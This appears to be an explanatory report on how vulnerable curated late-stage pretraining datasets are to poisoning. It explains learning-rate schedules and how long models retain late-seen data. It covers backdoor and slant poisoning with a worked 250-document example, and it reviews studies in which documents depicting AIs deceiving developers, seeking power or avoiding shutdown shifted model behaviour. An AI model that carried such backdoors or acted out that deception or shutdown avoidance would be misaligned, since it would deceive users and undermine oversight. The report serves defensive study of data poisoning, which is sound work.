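# Security of the curated datasets used in the last stage of language-model pretraining

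## What late-stage training data is and why it might be a target

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on text. Most of this text comes from ordinary web pages, and there is far more of it than any team could read. Near the end of training, developers switch to a smaller, selected collection of textbooks, code, worked mathematics, question-and-answer pairs and text written by other models. They save this collection for last because they expect it to improve the model more at that stage. For the same reason, a few hundred doctored documents in the collection could be more useful to an attacker than the same number of doctored pages on the open web. Whether they are depends on how training works, who handles the data and what anyone checks.

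### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The developer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, the larger the error. From the error a standard calculation yields the gradient, a number for each weight that measures how fast the error would grow if that weight went up. To make the error smaller, training moves each weight a little in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. Leaving aside refinements, each training step is then

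*new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient*

so the learning rate is the size of the change made to the model at each step.

Developers vary the learning rate over a training run. *MiniLingua* (Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model for 13 European languages that was trained on a simple schedule. The team raised the rate to 0.0025 over the first 6,000 steps, held it there for 40,000 steps, and cut it to 0.0005 when progress slowed. Over the final 10% of pretraining, they lowered it linearly to zero, which is called annealing. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for annealing: once a model is near a good solution, large steps risk moving it away from that solution, while small steps reduce the noise from each batch of text. The MiniLingua team also changed the data for that final 10%, drawing 30%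 of the text from higher-quality sources such as news, books, encyclopedias and government documents.

Mid-training is the last part of pretraining, run on smaller and more carefully chosen data. The term is used loosely. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one developer used it for adding long documents and more languages, and another for combining a falling learning rate with a new data mix. They stress that the model is still predicting the next token. They also distinguish mid-training from continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on a new domain without trying to preserve the original data mix. Mid-training often coincides with annealing, the phase in which the learning rate is lowered, but it need not. A late-stage dataset is any curated dataset used in either.

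Developers also decide how many times the model sees each dataset. Upsampling means showing a dataset more often than its size alone would imply, which gives each document in it, sound or corrupt, more chances to change the model's weights. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) made 8.4 passes over the best tenth of one German web corpus during the main phase of training their model, Soofi S, and left out the medium-quality pools of English web text in that phase. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) capped repetition of web text at seven passes for the general pretraining of the Olmo 3 models.

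Post-training comes last and turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts paired with desired answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model produces its own attempts and a grader's scores determine which behaviour is strengthened. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is partly a matter of convention. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes an Arabic-English model family, classes two further passes over new text as post-training, although they use pretraining's next-token objective and half of the mix is replayed from earlier pretraining data.

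### Published late-stage mixtures

Soofi S has one of the fullest published accounts of its training. Droste and colleagues trained it on about 20 trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.001, then on 5 trillion more while the rate fell a hundredfold. Because the model was still improving fairly quickly at that point, they added 1.58 trillion tokens at the low rate. They also tried lowering the rate to zero at the end, but discarded the result because benchmarks showed no clear gain. English web text fell from half of the mixture in the main phase to 36.4% in the late phase, while German rose from 7.2% to 15.3%.

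Developers who rely on late-stage data disagree about how best to use it. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled an annealing pool of 1.26 trillion tokens for their model Loopie, after a first stage that they put at 3 trillion tokens in one place and 2.28 trillion in another. About 2% of the pool was general web text that no model had rephrased. Although they call this stage annealing, they held the learning rate constant throughout because they thought a falling rate would weaken the effect of the good data they had saved for the end.

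*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a split similar to that of Soofi S, with 15 trillion tokens chosen for diversity, then 5 trillion chosen for quality while the learning rate dropped from 0.00025 to 0.0000025. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA switched a smaller model to the high-quality mix much later, 94% of the way through training. *Think Twice* (2026) describes the Metis-1.6 models, which had a total budget of only 805 billion tokens and an annealing mix of 40 billion.

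| Model and report | Late phase | Share of pretraining | Main contents of the late mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S, Droste and colleagues | 6.58 trillion tokens | about 25% | 36.4% English web, 16.4% code, 15.3% German, 11.8% reasoning |
| Loopie, Gao and colleagues | 1.26 trillion tokens | 30% or more | 27.8% instruction-style, 21.9% specialised synthetic, 20.7% code, 17.6% machine-rephrased web |
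| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 5 trillion tokens | 25% | about 38% filtered and synthetic web; also code, mathematics, law, instruction-style |
| Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues | 100 billion tokens | under 2% | 22.5% filtered web, 20% code, 19% synthetic mathematics, 14% question-and-answer |
| *Jais 2* | size not stated | 10% of compute | 40% mathematics, 24% general web, 20% Arabic, 15% code |
| MiniLingua, Aksenova and colleagues | size not stated | 10% | 30% high-quality text, the rest web |
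| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | size not stated | 6% | high-quality sources such as Wikipedia |
| Metis-1.6, *Think Twice* | 40 billion tokens | 5% | technical prose, formal proofs, competition mathematics, reference works |

The length of the late phase varies widely between models, so the term alone is not very informative. The phase is brief in Olmo 3 but takes up close to a third of the run in Loopie, where a dataset of fixed size would make up a correspondingly smaller share of it.

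### Instruction-style and synthetic text inside pretraining

Published pretraining mixtures now include prompts and answers, which a few years ago were mostly used in post-training, while pretraining used documents. Instruction-style text makes up 27.8% of Loopie's annealing pool. In Soofi S it makes up about 930 billion of 6.3 trillion tokens, or 15%. The share in the team's own category chart is 8.5%, apparently because the team counts the scientific part as reasoning. Olmo 3's mix is 6.1% instruction data and another 8.3% "thinking traces", which are step-by-step solutions that other models wrote.

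Developers include instruction data in late-stage pretraining because it works. Ettinger and colleagues ran one of their candidate mixes with and without instruction data and thinking traces, at equal length, and found that including them raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. Tu and colleagues cite experiments in which instruction data amounting to 1% of the training samples noticeably reduced the fine-tuning needed later. Gao and colleagues went furthest, adding a stage of 2 trillion tokens after annealing that they called "supervised pre-training". It used the data and objective of fine-tuning, where only the tokens of the desired answer count towards the error, at the scale of pretraining. They put conventional fine-tuning at 10 to 100 billion tokens.

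Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote or rewrote, has spread even further. The rows that the Olmo 3 team marks as synthetic make up about 57.5% of its 100 billion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a more extreme case. In the first of Beam's two mid-training stages, 90% of the mixture was new data and 10% was older text kept to preserve what the model already knew. Most of the new data came from pipelines in which several openly available models cleaned the source material, turned it into tasks and tutorials, solved the tasks and checked the solutions.

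Some of this material concerns values as well as skills. NVIDIA's pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with reasoning generated by a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A safety review that covers only the fine-tuning data would miss text of the same type that the model was trained on much earlier and in far larger amounts.

### Five kinds of source

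Late-stage text reaches a developer by five main routes, each with its own set of people who could touch it on the way.

Filtered web text is the most familiar kind of late-stage data. The Olmo 3 team took its largest late-stage component, 22.4 billion tokens, from the tenth of its web corpus that a quality classifier ranked highest. For a second component, the team listed scientific and educational sites by hand, crawled them, and kept the 2.83% of pages that scored highest. The text comes from whoever happened to write those pages.

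Publishers supply licensed archives under contract. The main phase of Soofi S's training included Genios, a collection of 916 German newspaper and trade-press archives with 193 million articles. Genios supplied 1.3% of the text in that phase and is the only source in the recipe that the public cannot obtain. Reflection licensed advanced textbooks and used them as raw material for synthetic exercises. Developers know who supplied the text they license, but the licence also prevents outsiders from checking it.

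Vendor-made data is text that a company produces or assembles for sale, such as expert-written problems with worked solutions. It is the hardest kind to see, and the published mixtures of Olmo 3, Soofi S and Loopie list no dataset as vendor-made. Indirect evidence of its place in the wider market comes from the public summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. According to the field-by-field breakdown in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the summary template has one entry for datasets under commercial licence from rights holders and another for private datasets from other third parties, such as database providers and data intermediaries. If a private dataset is not publicly known, the provider is asked to give a general description of it.

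Developers reuse open datasets heavily. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model mid-trained on Olmo 3's released 100-billion-token mix. Loopie's entire annealing pool came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, and Soofi S drew on both the Nemotron and the Olmo 3 releases. Reuse saves work and lets outsiders inspect the data, but it also means that a flaw in one popular file can end up in several unrelated models.

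Synthetic data is written by a model, called the generator, which usually works from a piece of human text, called the seed. For one Olmo 3 component, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and their comments into 101 million short multiple-choice items. Anyone tracing an odd claim in those items would have to consider the person who posted, the model that rewrote the post and the people who ran the pipeline. Reflection used many generators so that no single model's quirks would dominate the data.

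These kinds of data overlap. The Reddit items, for example, began as web text, became synthetic data, and are now an open dataset.

### What developers disclose

Nearly everything above comes from developers who release their models' weights, and even they differ greatly in how much they disclose. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 such releases against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University checklist. Thirty-seven met the criterion on how much data went into pretraining, but only three met the one on what share came from each domain. All three were among the 14 fully open projects; the other 27 releases had open weights but limited access to data and code. The criteria are strict, so a report can contain useful percentages and still fail.

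Disclosure does not reliably improve with time either. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, Islam and Zaman counted 28 criteria newly met and 38 no longer met. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources and their proportions, but its later reports give broader categories.

That audit does not cover the closed models of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies have generally described their training data by broad type (public web text, licensed material, synthetic data and so on), without giving the proportions, the order of phases or the names of most suppliers. Presumably they too finish on curated data, since nearly every developer that publishes its recipe does. They have not disclosed the size of their late phases or how much of the text comes from vendors.

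### Poisoning and its vocabulary

Poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what the model does. For example, someone could add cinnamon to some of the soup recipes in the training data. The poisoning works if the model later recommends cinnamon in soup.

The poison rate is the share of the training text that is poisoned, and it is hard to interpret unless the report of it states which text was counted. If 30 recipes in a collection of 10,000 equally long ones have been altered, the poison rate is 0.3% for the collection. If the collection supplies a tenth of the text in its training phase, the same 30 recipes make up 0.03% of that phase's text.

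A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, called the trigger, is present. For example, a model might answer in rhyme whenever the user writes the date in Roman numerals, and in ordinary prose otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker intended. If the model rhymes in response to 80 out of 100 prompts with Roman-numeral dates, the rate is 80%.

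A slant is a bias in the model's beliefs or judgments that needs no trigger, so any user may run into it. For example, the model might consistently favor tea over coffee when someone asks what to drink.

### A running example

A hypothetical developer pretrains a model on 1 trillion tokens and reserves the last 100 billion for the late phase. One of the datasets in that phase holds 10 million curated documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in all. The developer upsamples this dataset by training on it twice, so it fills 20 billion tokens, a fifth of the phase. An attacker has slipped 250 poisoned documents of the same length into the dataset, one in every 40,000.

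These sizes are realistic for a modest run. Metis-1.6 had a similar total, and the late phase made up a tenth of pretraining for MiniLingua and Jais 2. Olmo 3's mix includes a synthetic Python dataset of 10 billion tokens in 11.7 million documents.

| Denominator | Poisoned tokens | All tokens | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset, counted once | 250,000 | 10 billion | 0.0025% |
| The late phase, with the dataset shown twice | 500,000 | 100 billion | 0.0005% |
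| The whole run | 500,000 | 1 trillion | 0.00005% |

One and the same attack can therefore carry figures that differ by a factor of fifty.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that someone who corrupts a late-stage dataset gains unusual power over the finished model rests on four premises:

1. Data that a model sees late in pretraining has more influence on the finished model than its share of the training text would suggest.
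2. People outside the developer can alter that data before the model trains on it.
3. The alteration escapes the inspection that the data receives.
4. The effect on the model survives the rest of training, including post-training.

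## How much influence late data has on the finished model

The first premise is that text a model sees late in pretraining affects the finished model more than its share of the training data would suggest. Published experiments support this under some training settings but not others, usually depending on how high the learning rate still is when the model reaches that text.

### Repetition, concentration and retention

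"Influence" here can mean repetition, share of the phase, or retention. Repetition is the number of times the model sees a document, which is twice for each poisoned document in the running example. Share of the phase is the proportion of that phase's text that comes from the dataset, which is a fifth in the example, although the dataset supplies only 2% of the text in the whole run. Retention is how much of the change made at one training step remains in the weights when training ends.

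The developer chooses how often to repeat a dataset and how concentrated it is in the training mix, and the training recipe lists both. Retention, or how much of the data's effect remains in the finished model, is harder to know because it depends on the learning rate at that step and on everything the model trains on afterwards. The case for late data having special influence depends mostly on retention, since a developer could repeat or concentrate a dataset at any point in the run.

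### How the optimizer weights each step

Most developers train language models with an optimizer called AdamW. It adds two refinements to the simple training step. It rescales the gradient, so that the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate, and it shrinks every weight by a small fraction each time, which is called weight decay. With η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the weight decay, each step is

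*new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × rescaled gradient*

The shrinking applies to everything already stored in the weights, including the changes that earlier text produced. A change made at step i is therefore multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at every later step, and what remains of it at the end has the weight

*cᵢ = ηᵢλ × ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ), with the product taken over all later steps j*

These numbers and the remaining share of the random starting weights add up to one. The finished model is thus a weighted average of all the updates, each divided by λ to put it on the right scale. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why lowering the learning rate in a straight line to zero works so well. Small final steps average over more updates, which cancels more of the noise from individual batches. With that schedule, a 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss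 on 80 tokens per parameter than it did on 200 with the usual decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate.

How far back the average reaches depends on a single number,

*τ = 1 / (η_max × λ × T)*

where η_max is the highest learning rate and T the number of steps. If the rate never changes, τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages, so τ = 0.1 means a memory about a tenth of the run long.

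In the running example, the late phase is the last tenth of training, and this estimate ignores the short warm-up at the start. Each step in the last tenth shrinks the older contributions a little, leaving them at about exp(−A/τ) of their former size by the end. Here A is the area under the learning-rate curve over the last tenth, with the peak rate and the length of the run both set to 1. The last tenth supplies the rest, 1 − exp(−A/τ).

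| Learning rate | A | Weight of the last tenth, τ = 0.1 | Weight of the last tenth, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls linearly to zero over the whole run | 0.005 | 5% | 39% |
| Constant, then falls linearly to zero in the last tenth | 0.05 | 39% | 99% |
| Never falls | 0.1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

At τ = 0.1, the same late documents can have half, about four times or about six times the weight that their share of the text would suggest, depending on a schedule that the attacker does not control. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 13.

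Published recipes often look like the middle row. The learning rate for Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Ultra stayed high for most of the run and fell over roughly the last quarter. Reports seldom give τ, but some give the settings needed to calculate it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese video company Bilibili with a peak rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 0.1 and about 700,000 steps, which gives τ ≈ 0.029. The rate fell to 1% of its peak over the last 400 billion of 2.8 trillion tokens. If the decline was roughly linear, that final 14% of the text carries about 92% of the weight.

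The weighting behind the 92% figure measures how much of each training step's update survives in the finished model, not how much of the model's knowledge came from the final 14% of training. Each late gradient depends on weights that all the earlier text helped to produce, and late text on familiar subjects largely maintains what the model has already learned. The weighting therefore covers only part of what we need to know about a poisoned document.

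### The training re-evaluation curve

A more direct way to measure retention is to test the finished model on its own training data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness did this for nearly 600 training runs in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025). They plotted the final model's loss on each training batch, in the order the model had seen them. The batches all came from the same mixture of text, so differences along the curve reflect when the model saw a batch, not how hard the batch was. The final model does about as well on early batches as on text it has never seen, and noticeably better on batches from some later stretch, where the curve dips.

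The position of the dip depends mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on τ. Bergsma and colleagues varied the batch size, peak learning rate and weight decay separately, and found that runs with equal τ had nearly the same curve, whichever setting they had changed to reach that τ. The curves also matched between models of 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold difference in computation. A larger τ moves the dip earlier. The formula for cᵢ accounts for this. When the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the step with the greatest weight comes a fraction √τ of the run before the end, which is about 32% at τ = 0.1 and 10% at τ = 0.01.

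The weighting does not predict the whole curve, however. Early in training the real curves stay flat even where the weighting says that a batch should have left a clear trace. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to drift. An update improves the model's predictions on a batch given the values that all the other weights had at the time. As those weights move on, the old update remains in the sum but no longer helps much with the batch that produced it. To allow for drift they added a second term, so that the predicted curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

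*predicted loss = 1 − √c × tᵐ*

where c is the scaled AdamW weight and t is the fraction of training completed. The exponent m, which they fitted to small models, sets how strongly the formula discounts early updates. With a large m the curve stays near 1 for most of the run and follows the weighting only towards the end. Exponents fitted at 111 million parameters predicted the shape of the curves at up to 3.3 billion with a correlation of about 98%.

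A comparison by Bergsma and colleagues isolates the drift term well. They trained two 3.9-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size, so the AdamW weights were identical. One model started from a random initialization and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. Their curves differed in the way the drift term predicted. For the first premise, this means the AdamW weighting alone tends to understate the advantage of late text over early text.

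### Where a fixed amount of data does most

A model could have a low loss on an old batch only because it memorised that batch. Bergsma and colleagues therefore tested whether the dip also marks the best place to put useful data. They trained 30 models of 610 million parameters, ten for each of three learning-rate schedules. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens, of which 45 billion were general text and 5 billion came from a mixture rich in computer code. Within each group of ten, every model received the code mixture in a different tenth of training. They then measured the loss on code that none of the models had seen.

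Under every schedule, the best segment was the one where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped abruptly to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the best segment came before the drop. The ordinary training loss was misleading here because it falls quickly after the drop, which makes the low-rate period look like the time when the model learns most. Under the AdamW weighting, everything after the drop carries only about 3% of the total weight.

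Under a straight-line fall to zero, by contrast, the last tenth was the best of the ten. The settings in the paper give τ ≈ 0.1 for these runs, which matches the top row of the table almost exactly. The last tenth holds only 5% of the weight in that row, so its being the best shows how much the drift term matters. Even here, the curve turned upwards just before the end, and Bergsma and colleagues expect that a smaller dataset would do best slightly before the final steps.

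Researchers tested a smaller dataset on their 3.9-billion-parameter model. After its learning rate fell to zero, they raised it again and trained for another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion rich in mathematics. Placing the mathematics in the middle of this extra training gave better results than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small, as one would expect from 0.14% of the training steps.

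In the code experiment, all 30 models did better than a model trained without the code mixture. But only the best position under each schedule beat spreading the code evenly through the whole run, and the gain was moderate. Placing the code badly wasted some of it. This comparison gives little support to the idea that late data dominates the finished model.

The re-evaluation curve may also explain a puzzling result from Meta. The developers of Llama 3 tried annealing on the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter model improved strongly on the benchmark, but the 405-billion-parameter flagship did not. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final anneal covered only 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, so it lasted about three steps. Over those steps, the learning rate fell from an already tiny 0.0000008 to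 zero. The AdamW weights of the three steps are almost zero, so the model could have retained almost nothing from them.

This explanation is plausible, though nobody has retrained the 405-billion-parameter model with a longer phase to check. A stronger model also has less to gain from school problems, which would produce the same result. If the first explanation is right, a poisoned document in those last three steps would have done almost no harm.

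### How the learning rate and the order of data interact

Developers save good data for the end of pretraining, and most of them also lower the learning rate then. Several groups have found that the lower learning rate reduces how much the model learns from that data.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, either sorted from lowest to highest quality score or in random order. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text. Most of this advantage disappeared under standard schedules that lower the learning rate almost to zero, and less of it remained when the decay was longer or deeper. They argue that a small learning rate suppresses the useful part of each gradient along with the noise,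 just when the useful part is best.

One remedy is to lower the learning rate only to about a third of its peak. Another is to keep the rate constant and average the last few saved versions of the model, which removes noise without making the steps smaller. Combining both remedies with the sorted order raised the average benchmark score by a modest 1.64 points over random order with standard decay.

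The later study *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) was more systematic. It compared more than 250 training runs, varying only the timing of the curated data and keeping its amount and the total computation fixed. The main model, with 630 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more tokens, of which 10% to 48% were mathematical text. The researchers either saved all the mathematical text for a final stage that contained nothing else or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

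Mixing the mathematics in earlier gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, but the pure final stage gave the lower loss when the rate was constant. The same reversal appeared with different amounts of curated data and in a second model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token. Whether late data counts for more can therefore differ between training runs, even when the model and the data are the same.

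The researchers also searched for the best time to start lowering the learning rate, holding the data fixed. In all 19 searches, the best choice was to keep the rate high well after the curated data had arrived and lower it only during the last 10% to 40% of training on that data. A developer who follows this advice increases the influence of each curated document on the model, and presumably that of any corrupt one as well.

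Kotha and Liang (2026) used a much smaller share of special data in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, so their experiment is somewhat closer to an attack. They trained models of 150 million parameters for 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens from a target subject, which they could repeat. They measured each improvement by data efficiency, which is how many times more target text the weaker method would need to reach the same loss. When the target text came at the end, lowering the learning rate only in the last 10% of training made the mathematics text 28 times as data-efficient as lowering the rate throughout.

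Two of their other findings suggest that the end of training is not always the best place for target data. Mixing general text back into the final stage improved the loss on the target subject as much as using up to twice as much target data would have. For mathematics and instruction-style text, moving some of the target text into the early part of training helped further. For instruction-style text, the combined gain was 4.8-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for mixing alone. So surrounding a curated document with ordinary web text, or moving it earlier in training, does not necessarily weaken its effect.

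Li and colleagues on Bilibili's Index team ran a simpler four-way test, comparing two learning-rate schedules, each with and without a higher proportion of curated data in the last 10% of training. The cosine schedule lowered the learning rate smoothly over the whole run, while the other held it constant and lowered it only in the last 10%. The second schedule with extra curated data had the best average score, 38.10. With the cosine schedule, the extra curated data made the score slightly worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the model needs some time to adapt to a new mixture and that the learning rate was by then too low for it to do so. They plan further experiments to test this.

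A second comparison by the same team shows that a small amount of late data can have a large effect under the right conditions. From one saved model, they trained two versions through the low-rate phase, identical except that 7% of the text in one was instruction data. That version scored 51.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 43.8 for the other, and its score on GSM8K was more than double, at 28.9 against 12.8. It did worse on one of the eight benchmarks, HellaSwag, scoring 57.8 against 63.2. Instruction data resembles benchmark questions, so part of the gain is probably practice with the format, and Li and colleagues describe the effect as inflating scores. That would hardly matter to an attacker, who wants to change how the model responds to prompts.

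Batch size matters as well as the learning rate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, derived the best use of scarce good data in a simplified mathematical model and concluded that developers should cut the batch size when the good data begins. A smaller batch yields more training steps from the same text and gives each document a larger share of its batch's gradient. The team tested a schedule that drops the batch size, holds it low and raises it again at the end, using a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters and 108 billion tokens of mid-training. The average score over 14 benchmarks was 1.7 points higher than with a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant and then lowers it.

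Some developers have stopped lowering the learning rate late in training, as Gao and colleagues did for Loopie's annealing stage. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives a reason unrelated to data order. In its experiments, models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning when the pretraining rate never fell than when it was lowered. If this practice spreads, the bottom row of the table will describe more real models, and late data will influence them more.

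The AdamW calculation is also limited because some newer models use different optimizers. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained most of its 2-billion-parameter model with a variant of the Muon optimizer that rescales each block of weights to a fixed size after every step, so the formula for cᵢ does not carry over as it stands. Data order and learning-rate schedule still interacted. The paper compared two versions that started from the same saved model, just under a third of the way through training. One trained on 960 billion more tokens in random order with a falling learning rate. The other trained on the same pool sorted towards higher quality, with a constant rate at the end and averaging of saved versions. The second did better, and it was still ahead on mathematics after both had gone through identical fine-tuning.

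### Documents about AI behaviour placed only in mid-training

All the experiments so far measured skill. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing values in *Alignment Pretraining*, where they examined whether stories and articles about AI systems change how a model behaves when told it is an AI. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. With the help of several other models, they wrote millions of documents, ranging from news reports to science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one set the AI acts as its developers would wish, and in the other it deceives them, seeks power or avoids being shut down.

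Researchers measured the effect by giving each model short scenarios with two possible actions and counting how often it picked the bad one. The model trained without added documents picked it 45% of the time. When documents depicting good behavior made up about 1% of the text throughout training, the rate fell to 9%. Adding documents depicting bad behavior raised it only to 51%.

Some models were trained on the documents only during mid-training, the last 9% of the run, in which the documents supplied about 500 million tokens. Others were trained on the same 500 million tokens only in an extra final stage, the last 1%, where they made up half the text. Before post-training, later insertion produced larger changes in both directions. Models given the documents only late in the run shifted more than models given about eleven times as many of these tokens spread over the whole run.

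After post-training, the pattern was less clear. Models that had seen the good documents throughout training chose the bad action in 13.2% of cases, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in the final 1%. Late insertion therefore achieved nearly the same result with a tenth of the data. When documents showing bad behaviour were included throughout training, the model behaved better after post-training than one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly. Inserting these documents late, however, increased bad choices, and the increase lasted through post-training.

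This is the best available evidence that the first premise holds for values as well as skills, but several features of the experiment favour late data. Mid-training began by raising the learning rate again, which, on the AdamW account, increases retention. In the final-stage version, the documents were both late and fifty times as concentrated, so the effects of timing and concentration cannot be separated. The mid-training version is easier to interpret because the concentration stayed near 1%. But there was only one training run per condition, and Tice and colleagues say they cannot explain some of the patterns they saw.

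The documents also closely matched the test, because the researchers had written them around the same scenarios as the main set of questions, with nearly 3,000 documents per question. On a second set of questions, for which they had written no documents, the good documents still cut bad choices from 40% to 6%. The bad documents had no effect on that set in the models that saw them throughout training. At least in those models, the model learned about the situations the harmful text described but did not become worse in general.

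The experiment differs most from a covert attack in the amount of data. It used five hundred million tokens, about a thousand times what the 250 poisoned documents in the running example contribute over both passes. It is a fair model of a supplier who controls a whole dataset, or of a developer who includes a biased one without noticing, but it provides little evidence about what an outsider could do by slipping in a few hundred pages.

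### From benchmark loss to poison

A poisoned document updates the model in the same way as a textbook, so a schedule that preserves more of what the model learns from a curated dataset will also preserve more of what it learns from any poison in it. Bergsma and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could place biased or undesirable text away from the dip in the re-evaluation curve so that the model retains less of it. They have not tried this, and developers would need to know which text was undesirable.

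The sizes of these effects are much less certain to carry over from loss to attack success. Loss on a text is an average over many predictions and changes smoothly as the model sees more data, whereas an attack succeeds or fails on one particular behaviour. If attack success responded as smoothly, moving from the top row of the table to the bottom would help an attacker about as much as planting 13 times as many documents. But 500 exposures might be enough to teach the behaviour under every schedule, or too few under all of them, and in either case the extra weight would gain the attacker nothing.

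Forgetting probably also works differently for poison, in ways that depend on the kind of poison. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so later training on clean text should do little to remove the response. A backdoor planted early might therefore survive better than the re-evaluation curve implies, which would reduce the advantage of planting it late. Ordinary text constantly discusses the subjects of a slant, so later training would keep correcting it, and the end of training would be a much better place to introduce one. The results of Tice and colleagues before post-training fit that expectation, though they did not set out to compare the two.

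Studies disagree on whether the order of training affects what a model memorises. Bergsma and colleagues note that a large 2023 analysis found that order made little difference to which passages a model could reproduce word for word, while a 2024 study of the same family of models found that retention did depend on order and learning rate. They suggest that word-for-word reproduction is too coarse a measure to detect the effect. A backdoor might resemble this kind of memorisation, since it ties a specific response to a specific cue, or it might resemble the broader learning that the loss measures.

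Even for ordinary data, the re-evaluation curve ranks positions reliably only within one training setup. When the learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak, code placed in the final tenth of training gave better results on new code than many of the placements did when the rate fell to zero, although the model's loss on the placed batches was higher. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that some schedules lead to more memorising and others to more general learning. A developer therefore cannot use a percentage from the AdamW formula to forecast how well an attack would work. Developers have to measure the effect with poisoned data, as in an experiment that poisoned different checkpoints of the same models, or on the actual dataset by source ablation, which means repeating the phase without the source being tested.

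## How much poison is needed and whether later training removes it

A curated dataset is far smaller than the open web, so a given number of poisoned documents makes up a larger share of it. That helps an attacker only if the poison's effect depends on its share of the data. If a certain number of poisoned documents can implant a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text, the size of the dataset makes little difference. The attacker also needs the effect to survive the training that follows the late phase.

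### About 250 documents at every model size

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text.

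The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

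Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn. Model size and the amount of clean text grew together in the main comparison, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the text test dilution more cleanly. In those runs too, the number of poisoned documents determined the outcome, though the amount of text varied only fourfold.

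To test a wider range of settings with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published intermediate checkpoints. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Across runs, they varied the share of poisoned samples over 300 training steps from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded at similar rates once the models had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, even when the share of poisoned samples differed.

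The model needed somewhat more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when they filled half of a batch instead of a tenth. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text, and a crowded batch uses up many samples in one step. An attacker who adds a few hundred poisoned documents to a large dataset would not have this problem. In the running example, the model sees poisoned documents 500 times during the late phase, or about once every 50 batches of 4 million tokens.

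### Tests of position and learning rate

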